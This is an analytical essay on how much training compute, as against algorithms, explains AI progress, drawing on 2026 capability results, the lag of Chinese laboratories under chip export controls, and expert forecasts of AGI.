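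At the frontier, compute explained 80% to 90% of performance. Training compute for the top model grew about 5,000-fold over the period, while algorithms shared across the industry improved only 7.5-fold. The 5,000-fold estimate may be too high. The first top model, Llama 2 70B, took roughly 8×10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train, so 5,000-fold growth would mean that GPT-4.5, the last top model, took about 4×10<sup>27</sup>. That is eight times as much as Grok 4, the largest training run known to Epoch AI. If GPT-4.5 used no more compute than Grok 4, the growth was at most about 600-fold, still far more than the 7.5-fold improvement in algorithms.

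Efficiency mattered much more for smaller models. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score fell by a factor of 50 in about two years. Even after Mertens and colleagues accounted for the company and release date, some models turned compute into performance 41 times as efficiently as others. Developers therefore need good methods to match earlier models with little compute, but setting a record has mostly required more compute.

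The study can't show what compute would have achieved with worse algorithms. Its formula treats compute and algorithms as separate factors, an assumption that Gundlach and colleagues dispute, and nearly every developer was already using transformers by late 2022. The study therefore describes how much compute contributes once a method that scales well is available to everyone.

Most of these studies also describe pretraining, a stage of training that is becoming less important. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pretraining's share of compute at OpenAI and Anthropic will fall from 67% in early 2024 to 7% by late 2026. Over the same period, the share for post-training, which includes practice on problems with checkable answers, is projected to rise from about 5% to 55%. The companies are therefore moving most of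 their compute to a different method, and there is too little public data to say how quickly that method is improving.

### What the systems of 2026 can and cannot do

AI has progressed rapidly in mathematics. In July 2025, the best AI system scored about 5% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, from the newsletter Understanding AI, he found it with the company's model Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets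 a computer check every step.

Software has advanced quickly too. Genewein and colleagues mention a project in which AI translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks.

Paid office work is harder. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Despite this large improvement, the agent still fell short on almost three projects in five, so it is not yet AGI.

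This pattern is consistent with compute helping most where a program can check the answer. But scores on the Remote Labor Index also rose steeply, so either some of the skill carries over to messier work or developers have found ways to train on it.

Genewein and colleagues list several remaining weaknesses and report a fairly broad consensus that today's basic recipe will not reach human-level AGI without additions. One weakness is in continual learning. Developers fix a model's parameters when training ends, so the model doesn't learn from its work as a new employee would. It can keep notes and look them up later. Further training on new material can make it forget old skills. Models also struggle to make reliable decisions in settings that change in response to their actions.

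Unlimited compute would get around part of this, because a developer could avoid the forgetting by retraining the whole model every night with the day's experience added. For a model like Grok 4, that would take about 5×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP per user per night, so nobody will do it on real hardware. Nightly retraining might still not be enough, since one day's experience is a tiny addition to trillions of tokens. A person can often learn a task after seeing it done twice, but Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, doubted that models had become much better in recent years at learning from few examples, and thought developers had mostly given them more and better data.

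### Chinese laboratories as a natural experiment

An ideal experiment would give one of two equally good groups of researchers far less compute and compare their results. Export controls on advanced chips have created something a little like this in China.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, estimates from satellite images and other evidence that one of the largest Chinese AI data centers has the computing power of about 81,000 H100 chips. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, that is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. The constraint is chips rather than electricity, because Huawei makes too few and they do less work per watt than Nvidia's. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China.

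The gap between the models is much smaller. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capabilities index, on which Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by more than 14. 80,000 Hours gives a current figure of six and a half months. Some entries in Epoch AI's data show how loosely compute and ability can be connected:

| Model | Release | Training FLOP | Index |
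|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (US) | March 2023 | 2×10<sup>25</sup> | 126 |
| Grok 4 (US) | July 2025 | 5×10<sup>26</sup> | 147 |
| GPT-5 (US) | August 2025 | 7×10<sup>25</sup> | 150 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (China) | November 2025 | 4×10<sup>24</sup> | 145 |

Kimi K2 Thinking far outscored GPT-4 with a fifth of its compute, and came close to Grok 4 with less than a hundredth of the compute. GPT-5 scored slightly higher than Grok 4 with about an eighth of the compute. Epoch AI calls the compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative. Such figures also usually leave out compute spent on other models that helped with the training.

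If effective compute grows 11.25-fold a year, a laboratory with equally good algorithms and a sixteenth of the leader's compute will reach each level about 14 months later. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, made a similar estimate of 13 months, according to *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026). The institute attributed Chinese laboratories' shorter actual lag, six and a half months, to distillation from American models. China has rejected American accusations of malicious distillation.

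Distillation is the most serious confounder, because a laboratory that learns from another laboratory's stronger model benefits from the compute used to train that model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* adds that laboratories with little compute can copy innovations from the leaders without having to find out for themselves what works. The Chinese results therefore show that following the leaders takes much less compute than leading, but they are weaker evidence on whether any laboratory could lead with so little.

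Chinese companies also have more compute than their own data centers provide. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that they rent about a fifth of their total compute abroad, and about a third of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models. Smuggled chips are harder to count. Anthropic, which competes with these companies and wants stricter export controls, says China has followed so closely because of distillation and evasion of the controls.

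Differences other than compute probably also widen the gap. According to Qian, DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic at the end of 2025, Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much, and their suppliers of specialized training data are less developed. Laboratories in both countries pretrain on largely the same web text, which removes one possible confounder.

On November 16, 2026, the US government issued a rule requiring a license to supply chips to foreign data centers that rent more than a small cluster to Chinese companies. If officials enforce it and the gap between the models grows, that would be better evidence of how much compute matters, provided that distillation doesn't change at the same time.

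### What experts expect

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published its *Future of AI Research* report, which included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. In the survey, 76% said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is the closest available measure of opinion on whether compute is enough, but the question covered only current approaches at scales that someone might actually reach. A respondent could have answered "unlikely" and still believed that a different program would succeed on an unlimited computer. The approaches have also changed since then, as companies moved compute from pretraining to post-training.

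Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, drew a similar conclusion. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) summarizes his history of the field as an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and a new age of research from 2026. His opinion carries weight because he helped start the boom in deep learning. He also had a commercial interest in that conclusion, since his company was much smaller than those scaling fastest.

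Patel, who conducted that interview, was skeptical at the time for another reason. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he argued that companies would not need to train models separately on web browsers and spreadsheets if they were close to a system that learned as people do (Patel, 2025). He announced on November 13, 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, that he had changed his mind. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason. He now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

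Two weeks later, Patel hosted a debate published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. One participant, the researcher Ege Erdil, gave about a 20% chance that AI would start improving itself rapidly enough to surpass every human expert before 2029. His median estimate for when all work would be automated was 2040.

These forecasts estimate when AGI will arrive with compute, data and algorithms all improving, so even a correct one would not show that compute was the cause. They also don't add much independent evidence, because the forecasters are interpreting the same benchmarks and proofs as everyone else. They do show how much people still disagree about what that evidence means. Patel and Erdil had both seen what AI did to mathematics in 2026, but they disagreed about how soon the same would happen to other kinds of work.
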